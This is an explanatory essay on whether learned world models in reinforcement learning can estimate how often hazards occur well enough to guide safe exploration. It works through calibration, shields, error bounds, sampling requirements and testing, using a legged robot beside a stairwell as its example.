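# Can Learned World Models Estimate How Often Danger Occurs Well Enough to Guide Safe Exploration?

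## What it means to estimate the frequency of hazards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, learns by acting and seeing what reward follows. The agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet foresee. In a video game, a failed attempt only means restarting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times while learning to fly well. Safe exploration means keeping hazards (collisions, falls, or any other state or event the agent must avoid) below a set limit while the agent is still learning.

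An agent can avoid some crashes by first trying actions in a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. If the model predicts a crash, the agent can choose a different action. This works only if crashes happen in the model about as often as they do in reality, or at least if the more dangerous of two actions also looks more dangerous in the model.

The example here is a legged robot that has to cross a room with an open stairwell beside the shortest path. The hazard is falling into the stairwell. The robot can walk along the edge, keep some distance from it, or go around by the wall. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which a four-legged robot with a weakened knee has to choose between a flight of stairs and a long detour. Finding out by trial which one it can still manage would cause the falls it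 is trying to avoid.

### The learning loop

The loop starts with the robot acting while a log records its sensor readings, its actions, and whether it fell. A training procedure then fits the world model to the log. Given a state (position, speed, how wet the floor is) and an action (a step to the left), the world model predicts the next state, usually as a probability distribution. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action produces a sequence of states and actions called a rollout. Rollouts generated this way are called imagined, to distinguish them from real rollouts, which the robot carries out in the room.

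So far we have only a sequence of predicted positions. A learned cost model then assigns each state a number, such as 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a system in which separate networks predict the next state and the cost. The two networks can make errors independently. For example, the world model may correctly predict that the robot ends up four steps down the stairwell while the cost model scores that position as harmless.

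The predictions then have to influence what the robot does. A planner simulates many action sequences with the world model, discards those whose predicted safety violations exceed a limit, and picks the most rewarding of the rest. It executes the first action of that sequence, then plans again. Alternatively, simulated rollouts can be used to train the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a policy trained this way may not use the world model after deployment but can still carry its biases. Both methods tend to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, which is called model exploitation.

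Many systems also have a shield, or safety filter, between the choice of action and the motors. If the predicted risk of a proposed action is too high, the shield replaces it, typically with an action from a cautious backup policy. The robot then moves, perhaps not exactly as commanded, and the system adds what happened to the log and trains again on all of it.

Wang and colleagues divide this kind of loop into six stages, which they describe as functions rather than pieces of software because one network may perform several of them. One stage, which the account above skipped, estimates where the robot and everything else currently are. If a crate hides the stairwell from the camera and the estimate loses track of the opening, the robot can walk into the stairwell even if every later stage works correctly.

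### A frequency of what, exactly

Hazard frequency is the probability that a given policy meets a hazard within a stated number of steps from a stated start. Writing π for the policy, s for the start and H for the number of steps (the horizon):

F(π, s, H) = P(the state at some step from 1 to H lies in the hazard set, given start s and policy π)

In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) estimate the complement of the hazard probability, which is the probability that every state stays safe over the next n steps under a fixed policy. They sample imagined rollouts and count how many stay safe. If 330 of 1,000 imagined crossings end in the stairwell, the estimated probability of staying safe is 67% and the estimated hazard frequency is 33%.

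The hazard frequency depends on the policy, the starting point and the number of steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot needs ten harmless steps from the door to reach the stairwell and then twenty steps to get past it. If it walks along the edge, it has a 2% chance of falling at each of those twenty steps. Over the full thirty steps from the door, the hazard frequency is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over fifteen steps it is about 10%, and over ten steps it is zero. If the robot starts at the edge instead of the door, the ten-step figure rises to 18%. If the policy keeps the robot well clear of the edge, with a 0.05% risk at each of the twenty steps, the thirty-step figure from the door falls to 1%. The room is the same in every case, so a room or a world model has no hazard frequency until the policy, starting point and number of steps are specified.

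The zero over ten steps may be misleading, because an estimate can be exactly right for its horizon and still miss the moment when an accident becomes unavoidable. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a cartoon robot that looks two squares ahead. It can avoid a vat of acid right next to it, but it cannot tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat. By the time that vat comes into view, the robot cannot get off the belt.

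A hazard frequency also depends on which policy the agent is assumed to follow. Goodall and Belardinelli's estimate assumes that the agent continues with its present policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability of staying safe if the agent acts as safely as it can after the proposed action. For a robot at the edge, the probability of danger could be 33% under its present policy and nearly zero under the safest one, because it could turn away. Both are legitimate hazard frequencies. The policy is less clearly defined in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), whose model predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state in exactly 1, 2, 3 or more steps. Adding the probabilities for steps up to H gives a hazard frequency, but the training data span the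 agent's whole past, so the result reflects a mixture of its past behaviour rather than its current policy.

Much of the literature limits the expected cumulative cost, which is the average total cost a policy incurs over the horizon, rather than the frequency of hazards. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular formulations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that limiting this cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of ever leaving the safe set. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it takes on a yellow stripe around a stairwell. One policy takes one step on the stripe in every crossing. Another takes ten steps on it in one crossing out of ten and none in the others. Both average a cost of 1 per crossing, but their hazard frequencies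 are 100% and 10%. If the robot instead incurs the cost only for a fall that ends the crossing, the expected cost equals the hazard frequency, as long as later costs count as much as early ones, because the robot can fall only once per crossing.

### Four standards for an estimate

Suppose the robot has four routes from door to desk: by the wall, wide of the stairwell, near it, and along the edge. The true hazard frequencies over thirty steps are 0%, 1%, 6% and 33%, respectively. The robot is still exploring and takes each route equally often, so its base rate, meaning how often the hazard occurs across all the situations considered, is 10%. The limit for any single crossing is a 5% chance of the hazard. The table compares the true frequencies with the estimates of four imaginary world models.

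| | True | Flat model | Reversed model | Halved model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0% | 10% | 33% | 0% | 4% |
| Wide | 1% | 10% | 6% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Near | 6% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 60% |
| Edge | 33% | 10% | 0% | 16.5% | 30% |
| Average over routes | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 24% |
| Routes in the right order? | | no | no | yes | no |
| Right side of the 5% limit | | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

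The least demanding standard is getting the overall rate right. The flat model and the reversed model both meet it, so either is good enough for predicting the total number of falls in the next thousand crossings, which is 100. But the flat model is useless for choosing a route, and the reversed model is worse because it sends the robot along the edge.

Giving the right probability in each situation is much more demanding, and none of the four models does it. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Medical statisticians face the same question with patients, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of calibration in *Calibration*. Mean calibration requires only the right overall rate. Weak calibration also requires that the estimates are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too close to the average rate. Moderate calibration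 requires, for example, that the event happens in 10 out of every 100 cases with an estimated risk of 10%. Strong calibration requires estimated risks to match observed frequencies for every possible combination of circumstances, which they call utopian.

A model can be moderately calibrated, the middle of that scale, without being able to tell a safe route from a deadly one. The flat model gives every crossing a 10% risk, and ten crossings in a hundred do end in a fall, so it is well calibrated in the usual sense. That calibration may not last. Once the robot has learned to use only the wall and wide routes, the base rate drops to 0.5%, and the flat model overstates the risk by a factor of twenty, although the stairwell has not changed. A learning robot causes such a shift every time its policy improves. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same problem in medical models that are built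 where a disease is common and overstate the risk where it is rarer.

Ranking actions correctly is a separate matter, which statisticians call discrimination. The halved model ranks every action correctly, even though all its estimates above zero are wrong. A robot that always takes the safest available route needs only the correct ranking, but one that trades risk against something else also needs accurate magnitudes. Suppose a fall counts as much as 200 seconds of delay, and the near route is eight seconds faster than the wide one. The near route actually adds five percentage points of risk, equivalent to ten seconds of delay, so the wide route is better. The halved model puts the added risk at the equivalent of only five seconds, so the robot takes the near route. Training methods that apply a weight to cost, usually called a multiplier, also depend on magnitudes. Iqbal and Kumar similarly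 distinguish confidence that a route is the preferred one from the probability that the robot can complete it.

The halved model is at least easy to correct, because a modest number of real outcomes would be enough to show that its estimates are consistently too low. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies to predicted risks, uses held-out data to adjust the probabilities without changing their ranking, so it cannot fix the reversed model.

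A shield needs estimates that fall on the same side of its threshold as the true frequencies. The coarse model's estimates are far from the true frequencies and do not rank the routes correctly, but a shield using them with a 5% limit would allow and block the right routes. The halved model ranks the routes well, but the same shield would let the near route through at an estimated 3% when the true figure is 6%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how errors in the world model can make a safety filter needlessly conservative or, worse, overconfident in unsafe regions. A model whose estimates fall on the correct side of one threshold may fail at another. If the limit were 20%, a shield using the halved model would let the edge route through as well, and one using the coarse model would block the near route despite its true figure of 6%.

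People often score threshold decisions by what happened afterwards. Recall is the share of real hazards that the model predicts, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it predicts a hazard. These scores make a model look worse than it is. A perfect model would output the true column of the table. If it raises an alarm whenever the risk is above 5%, then in 400 crossings, a hundred on each route, it raises an alarm for 39 of the 40 falls, a recall of 97.5%. It also raises an alarm for 161 of the 360 safe crossings, a false alarm rate of about 45%. Its estimates are still correct, because most crossings on a 6% route and two thirds of those on a 33% route end safely.

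### Learning about danger without meeting it

All of these standards assume that there are true frequencies to compare against and data to learn them from, but both are hard to obtain in safe exploration. Latyshev and colleagues point out that learning an accurate world model requires visiting states that may be unsafe, while avoiding every such state would require knowing in advance where the hazards are. Imagined rollouts do not solve this problem, because they contain only what the world model learned from the log or extrapolated from it. If the robot has never been near the stairwell, any falls simulated there are guesswork.

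The robot's uncertainty here is usually called epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data and would shrink with more. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even with plenty of data, such as whether the robot will slip on a particular step across a wet floor. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that the distinction between the two depends on how one sets up the problem. For example, a robot with sensors in its feet may be able to partly predict slips that look random to a robot without them.

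More data reduces uncertainty only if it bears on the question, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose a dark rectangle on the room's floor is equally likely to be a mat or a hole, and the robot only ever walks by the wall, where its footing is the same in either case. After ten thousand crossings, the odds are still even, because the crossings provide no information about the rectangle. One step onto it would settle the question. The uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance, yet the robot's ordinary data can't reduce it. Young also shows that if only a small share of the data comes from the informative place, as when a cautious robot deliberately avoids it, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share.

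However clever the agent is, it needs some kind of help to do better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that may always decline to act. Declining is safe, but the agent then learns nothing about what acting would have done. They conclude that any meaningful guarantee needs an added assumption, and they sort earlier work by the assumption it makes. The agent may know the safety rule from the outset (a floor plan), have a fallback that is certainly safe (standing still), or be able to ask a mentor. Their own proposal assumes a safe fallback and also that similar situations have similar outcomes,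 so the agent can cautiously extend what it knows to situations close to familiar ones. They prove that even under these assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee good results when everything the agent meets is far from what is familiar.

In practice, many methods accept a few hazards in order to gain information. The limit in the definition of safe exploration is then above zero, and the agent uses its estimates to decide which risks to take within that limit. Brorholt and colleagues give an example in which the data so far put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield that uses the worst case blocks the action, while one that uses the best case allows it. Blocking the action is safer at first, but the agent then gets no new data about it, and the interval stays as wide as it was. So a robot that underestimates the risk of the stairwell will eventually discover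 the error by falling in, but one that overestimates the risk of a harmless dark mat will keep going around it and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

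## What theory says about estimating rare hazards with a learned model

A world model predicts one step at a time. When it is used to estimate how often a hazard occurs over many steps, small errors in single steps can add up to a large error in the estimate. Theory gives an upper bound on that error.

### From one step to fifty

The usual measure of one-step error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that at a spot beside the stairwell, the robot's next step has a 2% chance of ending in a fall, a 90% chance of landing where it aimed, and an 8% chance of landing slightly to one side. The world model gives 1%, 90% and 9%. The total variation is 0.01, because the largest difference for any event is one percentage point.

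Now imagine a real robot and a simulated one setting off from the same state with the same policy, and let ε be the largest one-step total variation anywhere in the room. It is always possible to pair up the random outcomes of a real and a simulated step so that they differ with a probability of at most ε. In the example, 99 of 100 paired steps end the same way, and in the remaining one the real robot falls while the simulated one lands to the side. So two robots that are still in the same state have at most a chance of ε of parting at the next step. After H steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^H, and as long as they are together, either both have fallen or neither has. Only pairs that have parted can make the two hazard frequencies differ:

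|F(model) − F(real)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ H × ε

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Goodall and Belardinelli credit to Kearns and Singh (2002).

Suppose the true hazard frequency is 1% over 50 steps and the estimate must be within half a percentage point. Then 50 × ε can be at most 0.005, so the one-step error ε can be at most 0.0001. If the risk is the same at every step, it is about 0.02% per step, and the permitted error is half of that. The bound is nearly tight in this case, because a model that estimates the risk at 0.03% per step has a one-step error of 0.0001 and gives a frequency of 1.49%, almost half a percentage point too high. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound over 50 steps is about 40 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a 1% hazard.

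An ε of 0.0001 is hard to reach because total variation covers every event, relevant or not. Suppose the landing point of each step varies with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the model gets this spread right but the average landing point slightly wrong. To keep the total variation below 0.0001, the predicted average must be within about 2.5 micrometres of the true one. An error of one millimetre gives a total variation of 0.04, although it would make no difference to a robot a metre from the stairwell. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption of a small error in every state "quite strong". They suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety, but this helps only if someone knows which states those are.

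### Estimating the risk by sampling

The lemma compares exact frequencies, but a shield estimates them from a limited number of imagined rollouts, which adds a sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error whatever the frequency in the model is. To come within e of that frequency with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run m rollouts, where

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

For half a point at 95% confidence, that is about 74,000 rollouts.

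Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem on shielding splits the permitted error equally between the model and the sampling. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many rollouts, so the number needed rises to 2 ln(2/δ)/e², or about 295,000. The model's half is a quarter of a percentage point, so over 50 steps its one-step error may not exceed 0.00005.

The 2023 version of the theorem allows twice that, 0.0001, and according to its proof the resulting error in the hazard frequency is at most a quarter of a point. The model with a risk of 0.03% per step instead of 0.02% is a counterexample. Its one-step error is 0.0001, but its hazard frequency is off by 0.49 points, which leaves almost none of the allowed error for sampling. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) avoids the problem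 with a stricter condition, which limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, to e²/(2H²) in every state. By a standard inequality, the total variation is then at most e/(2H), which is 0.00005 in this example.

Estimating a rare hazard takes fewer rollouts than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because the inequality also has to hold for a hazard frequency of 50%, where counts vary more. If the frequency in the model is around 1%, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,500 rollouts for the same precision. Still, 295,000 rollouts of 50 steps would take nearly 15 million model steps before each action. In their 2023 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli used 512 rollouts and a wide margin. They permitted a 10% risk but set aside nine percentage points for error, so the shield accepted an action only if at most five of the 512 rollouts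 were unsafe. By their theorem, that gives a confidence of about 75%, and only if the world model is accurate enough.

Those rollouts also covered only 15 steps, because errors accumulate in longer ones. A separate network, called a safety critic, estimated the cost beyond that point to extend the horizon to 30 steps. The theorem has no term for the critic's error, and more rollouts do not reduce the world model's error.

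### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The lemma describes the worst case, in which every one-step error pushes the hazard frequency in the same direction. Real errors may partly cancel. The edge route, for example, has twenty steps at a 2% risk each and a hazard frequency of 33.2%. If the model puts the risk at 3% for ten of those steps and at 1% for the other ten, its hazard frequency is 33.3%, which is almost exactly right even though the bound allows an error of up to 20 percentage points.

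If the model instead estimates the risk at 1% for each of the twenty steps, perhaps because it represents the floor as drier than it is, it predicts a hazard frequency of only 18.2%. The error is 15 points, which is not far from the limit. The one-step errors are the same size in both models, so we cannot judge from their average size whether the hazard frequency is accurate. Its accuracy depends on whether the errors have a common cause.

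### Learning from very few falls

Goodall and Belardinelli analyse how much data it would take to make the one-step error small enough in environments with a finite number of states. They use the simplest possible world model, which counts how often each action led to each next state. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, their theorem requires about ten billion tries of each action in each state to bring the total variation below 0.0001 at 95% confidence. This is again a worst case. For a fall that happens once in 5,000 tries, the normal approximation gives about 77,000 tries for the same precision, but those tries would include about fifteen falls and cover only one action in one state.

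A log of ordinary length may contain no falls. If each step carries an independent risk r of a fall, the chance that N steps contain none is (1 − r)^N. For 10,000 steps at a risk of 1 in 10,000, that is 37%. The chance of exactly one fall is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A model that reproduced the rate in the log would therefore estimate the risk as zero in 37% of cases and as at least twice the true value in 26%. Reducing the chance of a log without falls to 5% takes 30,000 steps. If a better policy cuts the risk to a tenth, 10,000 new steps will contain no fall in 90% of cases, so the same number of steps provides less data on falls as the robot improves.

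A bound in percentage points does not help much with rare hazards, because the permitted error has to be small compared with the risk itself. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, it will fall in about 0.5% of 50-step runs. A model in which the robot never falls is off by only half a percentage point, so it meets the standard set above despite missing the hazard entirely.

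Even when the log contains falls, they may barely affect training. Training usually minimises an average loss over the whole log, often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose the robot falls once in 10,000 steps and the model puts the risk at one in a million. Correcting this hundredfold error would lower the average loss by 0.00036. If predicting everything else (joint angles, camera images) adds an average loss of 1 per step, reducing that part by just 0.05% would lower the total more, by 0.0005. A cost model trained on squared error would have an average loss of only 0.0001 if it predicted "no fall" everywhere.

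DreamerV3, the world model in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, works with compressed internal states instead of complete descriptions of the room. Its training reduces the KL divergence between the next internal state it predicts and the one it computes after seeing the next image. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this divergence limits the error about the real state, provided the internal state keeps everything relevant from the past. But training only makes the divergence small on average over the log, while their theorem requires it to be small in every state.

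The two-robot argument shows when a small average error is enough. The robots can only diverge in states that the policy visits, so the one-step errors along its real path limit the error in its hazard frequency. Suppose a cautious robot spends one step in 10,000 at the edge, and the model is completely wrong there and perfect elsewhere. The average total variation is 0.0001, and over a typical 50 steps of the same cautious policy, the hazard frequency is off by at most half a percentage point. The same average does not limit the error for a new policy that walks along the edge, and exploration consists of trying such new policies.

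### Choosing the action that looks safest

A planner that chooses actions by their estimated risk tends to pick ones whose risk the model has underestimated. Suppose it compares 100 actions, each with a true risk of 5%. The model's estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the errors are independent and average zero. The lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about 2.5 standard errors too low, which puts it near zero, and there is a 90% chance that at least one estimate is below 1%. A shield with a 1% limit should block all 100 actions, but if it uses the same estimates as the planner, it will usually let the robot take one that appears almost free of risk, even though the robot falls 5% of the time when it takes that action.

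This is model exploitation in its simplest form. It can happen with an unbiased model and a well-designed planner, and a test on randomly chosen actions would show that the estimates are right on average. Searching more options makes it worse. The lowest of ten estimates would average about 1.9%, and training a policy on millions of imagined rollouts searches far more than 100 options.

The example exaggerates in two ways. Similar actions tend to share their errors, so 100 slightly different steps to the left may give the planner only a few independent chances to find a low estimate. Real actions also differ in risk, so a low estimate partly reflects a lower true risk. Suppose the true risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The action with the lowest estimate then has an estimated risk of about 1.5% and a true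 risk of about 3.2%. The robot is safer than if it had chosen at random, but its estimate for the chosen action is less than half the true value.

### Preparing for the worst plausible model

An agent can keep every model that fits the data, rather than just one, and judge each action by the highest risk that any of them predicts. If the true environment is among these models, the real risk is no higher than that prediction. A planner then cannot exploit one model's underestimate of the risk, because an action counts as safe only if every model in the set predicts that it is safe.

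In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the most worried member's estimate of the danger cannot be lower than the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues give each theory a starting probability and update it with Bayes' rule as data come in.

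If the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the probability of the true theory tends towards 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the agent only needs to consult the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk, because that theory's predicted risk is then at least as high as the true risk. The proof gives no number for how many observations are enough. Evidence against a wrong theory grows on average by the KL divergence per observation. For a theory that predicts a one-in-a-million risk when the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the divergence is 0.00036, the same as in the training loss. At that rate, it would take about 8,300 steps for the evidence to favour the true theory by 20 to 1.

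A learning robot's observations are not independent samples, because its policy keeps changing. A theorem for this case guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability assigned to the true theory never drops below δ times its starting value. One resulting upper bound on the true risk takes each theory's current probability times the risk it predicts, and divides the highest of these products by δ times the true theory's starting probability. This bound is often useless. For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories at the start, δ is 5%, and the highest product comes from a theory with a current probability of 1% and a predicted risk of 50%. The bound is then about 102, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

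Their stronger bound uses a set of theories. The agent ranks theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the agent gives the dark rectangle on the floor a 90% probability of being a mat, 9% of being a hole and 1% of being a loose board. If α is 5%, the mat and the hole stay in the set and the loose board drops out. If stepping into a hole always causes a fall and stepping on a loose board does so half the time, the average risk over all three theories is 9.5%, but the highest risk in the set is 100%.

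The guarantee holds if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk in the set is never below the true risk, at any time and for any action. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005, so even very unlikely theories stay in the set. Suppose a route is safe, but a false theory with the same starting probability as the true one gives it a 1% risk per crossing. The robot would need nearly a thousand safe crossings to eliminate that theory, but a shield with a risk limit below 1% would not allow any of them.

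Bengio and colleagues tested this on an "exploding bandit", a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to an arm's average reward. There are only 1,024 possible lists, so the agent can calculate the probability of each exactly, and the true list is always among them. A reward above a threshold makes the machine explode, which ends the episode. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 actions, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

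Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with an α close to zero, as the proof requires, rejected almost every action, and both deaths and rewards were rare. With an α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. With values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that uses the average risk over all theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. A guardrail that knew the true risks kept deaths near zero when the risk limit was low, but many agents died when the limit was 10% per action. An agent that takes 25 actions at a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying, so accurate estimates do not keep it safe if the limit ignores the number of steps.

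They also checked how often the highest risk in the set was at or above the true risk. When α was large, this happened more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually produced an underestimate, and the good overall score came from the less dangerous arms. The experiment was also a favourable test, because real robots don't have a complete list of 1,024 theories, and the explosions were not rare.

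### Sets of models for physical systems

For a robot in continuous motion, the set usually consists of a prediction and a margin around it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, treat every environment within the margins as plausible. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from earlier data or a simulator. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is within the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

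The proof assumes that the true environment lies within the margins everywhere, that its smoothness has a known limit, and that the cautious policy is safe to begin with. Wendl and colleagues call a set of models well calibrated if it contains the truth in every state, including states the robot has never visited, which is a different requirement from the calibration of probabilities.

Finding the worst environment within the margins is computationally intractable, so SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. The proof requires a very large penalty. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 (each later step counts 1% less than the one before), there are four state variables, the margins are two standard deviations, and all other constants are 1. The penalties alone would then exceed a budget of 0.05 unless the uncertainty along the cautious policy's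 path were less than a millionth of the random noise in each step.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, do not use probabilities. They assume a deterministic environment, and their model gives a set of possible next states for each action. The robot may act only inside a feasible zone, and none of the possible next states may lie outside it. They prove that this zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it. That requires assuming, as Liaw and Plaut do, that similar situations have similar outcomes (continuity).

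Suppose the robot has stepped left from 50 cm away from the stairwell and landed at 40 cm, and that moving the starting point shifts the landing point by at most twice as much. The same step from 45 cm must then land between 30 and 50 cm from the edge, so the robot can safely try it. From 25 cm, the landing point could be up to 50 cm from the known one, which could put the robot in the stairwell, so it must first collect data from starting points closer to 25 cm. Yang and colleagues show that this process can stop before the robot has reached everything that is safe, because it may be impossible to reduce the remaining uncertainty without risk.

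### When no plausible model contains the hazard

All of these guarantees assume that the true environment is in the set. If it is not, independent data drive the probabilities towards the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppose a loose board causes a fall in 5% of steps on it, but the agent's only two theories put the risk at 0.1% and 1%. After 100 steps on the board with five falls, the evidence favours the 1% theory by about 42,000 to 1. The agent is now almost certain that the risk is 1%, a fifth of its true value. Taking the worst case over both theories would not have helped, because neither puts the risk above 1%.

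In this case, comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal that something is wrong, because if the risk were really 1%, five or more falls in 100 steps would happen only about 0.3% of the time. But the robot has to fall several times first. If it has not fallen yet, there may be no warning at all. A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. If they all learned from the same log, which contains no falls, they may all predict that the board will hold. Their disagreement is then small, and so is the penalty that SOOPER adds for uncertainty.

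Assuming continuity also works poorly for this kind of hazard. If a robot's foot lands one centimetre further over an edge and the robot drops three metres, the difference in the result is 300 times the difference in the starting point. An agent that assumes a lower factor may wrongly rule out the fall, but one that allows for a factor of 300 can learn almost nothing from nearby data, because a step taken five centimetres away would leave the landing point uncertain by 15 metres. Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent already knows which states are forbidden. With a floor plan, for example, the model only has to predict whether a foot will cross the edge, but the agent would still lack information about hazards the plan doesn't show, such as loose boards.

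A faulty sensor can also remove a hazard from the set. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts whether harm happens with one that predicts whether the system records it. The two agree as long as the recording works. If the robot's fall detector breaks in a fall and reports a normal step, that observation counts as evidence for the second theory and against the first, which is correct. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the first such failure, so until then the agent can treat tampering with the detector as a harm to avoid.

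One could add a theory that any untried step may be fatal. The set would then include the loose board, but also every sound board the robot has not yet stepped on. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

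## How a hazard estimate is checked against the truth

Testing the assumptions behind these guarantees requires comparing the world model's estimates with outcomes the model did not produce. If the hazard is rare, this takes many trials.

### How many trials it takes

If the robot crosses the room n times and never falls, the 95% upper limit on the hazard frequency is about 3/n, because at that frequency the (1 − r)^N formula from the previous section gives about a 5% chance of n crossings without a fall. After 100 crossings without a fall, the limit is about 3%. Showing that the frequency is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 crossings without a fall, or about 4,700 if the robot falls once.

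Measuring the frequency of falls takes far more crossings. The standard deviation of the number of falls is roughly the square root of the expected number, so a standard error of 10% of the true frequency requires about 100 falls. If 1 crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall, that takes about 100,000 crossings.

Refuting a bad estimate takes fewer crossings. Suppose the model puts the frequency of falls at 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 crossings, the robot will fall about ten times, while the model predicts five. If the model were right, ten or more falls would happen only about 3% of the time. At the true rate, the chance of seeing that many is slightly better than even, so 10,000 crossings are about enough to catch an error of a factor of two.

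All of these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. If a wet floor stays wet for a whole crossing, 100,000 steps from 200 crossings may give little more information than 200 independent trials. Small samples can also hide a real correlation. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot dynamics model's uncertainty estimates and found that a correlation that looked like chance on four trajectories averaged 0.66 on twenty.

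### Where the truth comes from

In some tests, the designer fixes the true probabilities. A ball that lands exactly on top of a symmetrical peg should go left half the time, and Bengio and colleagues could calculate the risk of every arm of their exploding slot machine. These probabilities have no sampling error, but the frequency measured from a model's imagined outcomes does. Even with a perfect model, the share of 50 imagined drops that go left would differ from 50% by 5.6 percentage points on average, so *PAWBench* (2026), a benchmark of this kind for video models, also simulates the error that sampling alone would cause. Such probabilities are available only for simple scenes, and a model that predicts the ball correctly may still be wrong about a more complex scene, such as a stairwell.

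A simulator allows more realistic situations. The tester can reset it to the same state repeatedly and count how often each action, including those the agent would never have chosen, leads to a hazard. *MA-WAM* (2026), which describes a planner for teams of agents, uses such resets to compare eight candidates from the same state over eight steps. In five settings, the learned model ordered pairs of candidates correctly 58% to 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That test compared rewards rather than hazard frequencies. To measure a hazard frequency of 1 in 1,000 to within 10%, the tester would need 100,000 runs for every candidate.

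Researchers treat the simulator as the truth only by convention, and its floor may be drier than the real one. Sometimes the reference is itself a learned model. Wang and colleagues point out that its value as evidence then depends on whether it is independent enough of the system being tested and covers the relevant conditions.

Logs from real operation avoid this problem. If a fleet of robots has made a million crossings, its logs give the rate of falls on real floors. But that rate is an average over the policies and situations in the logs, so it would match even the flat model from the first section, which gives every route a 10% risk. It also leaves out any falls the robots failed to record.

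Another approach is to collect cases known to have ended in a hazard and measure the model's recall, the share of those cases it predicts. A hundred recorded falls are enough to measure recall with a standard error of five percentage points or less, whereas an unselected sample would need 100,000 crossings to contain that many. The tester also needs cases without a hazard, because a model that always predicts a fall has perfect recall. For this reason, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) combines accident footage with collision-free clips.

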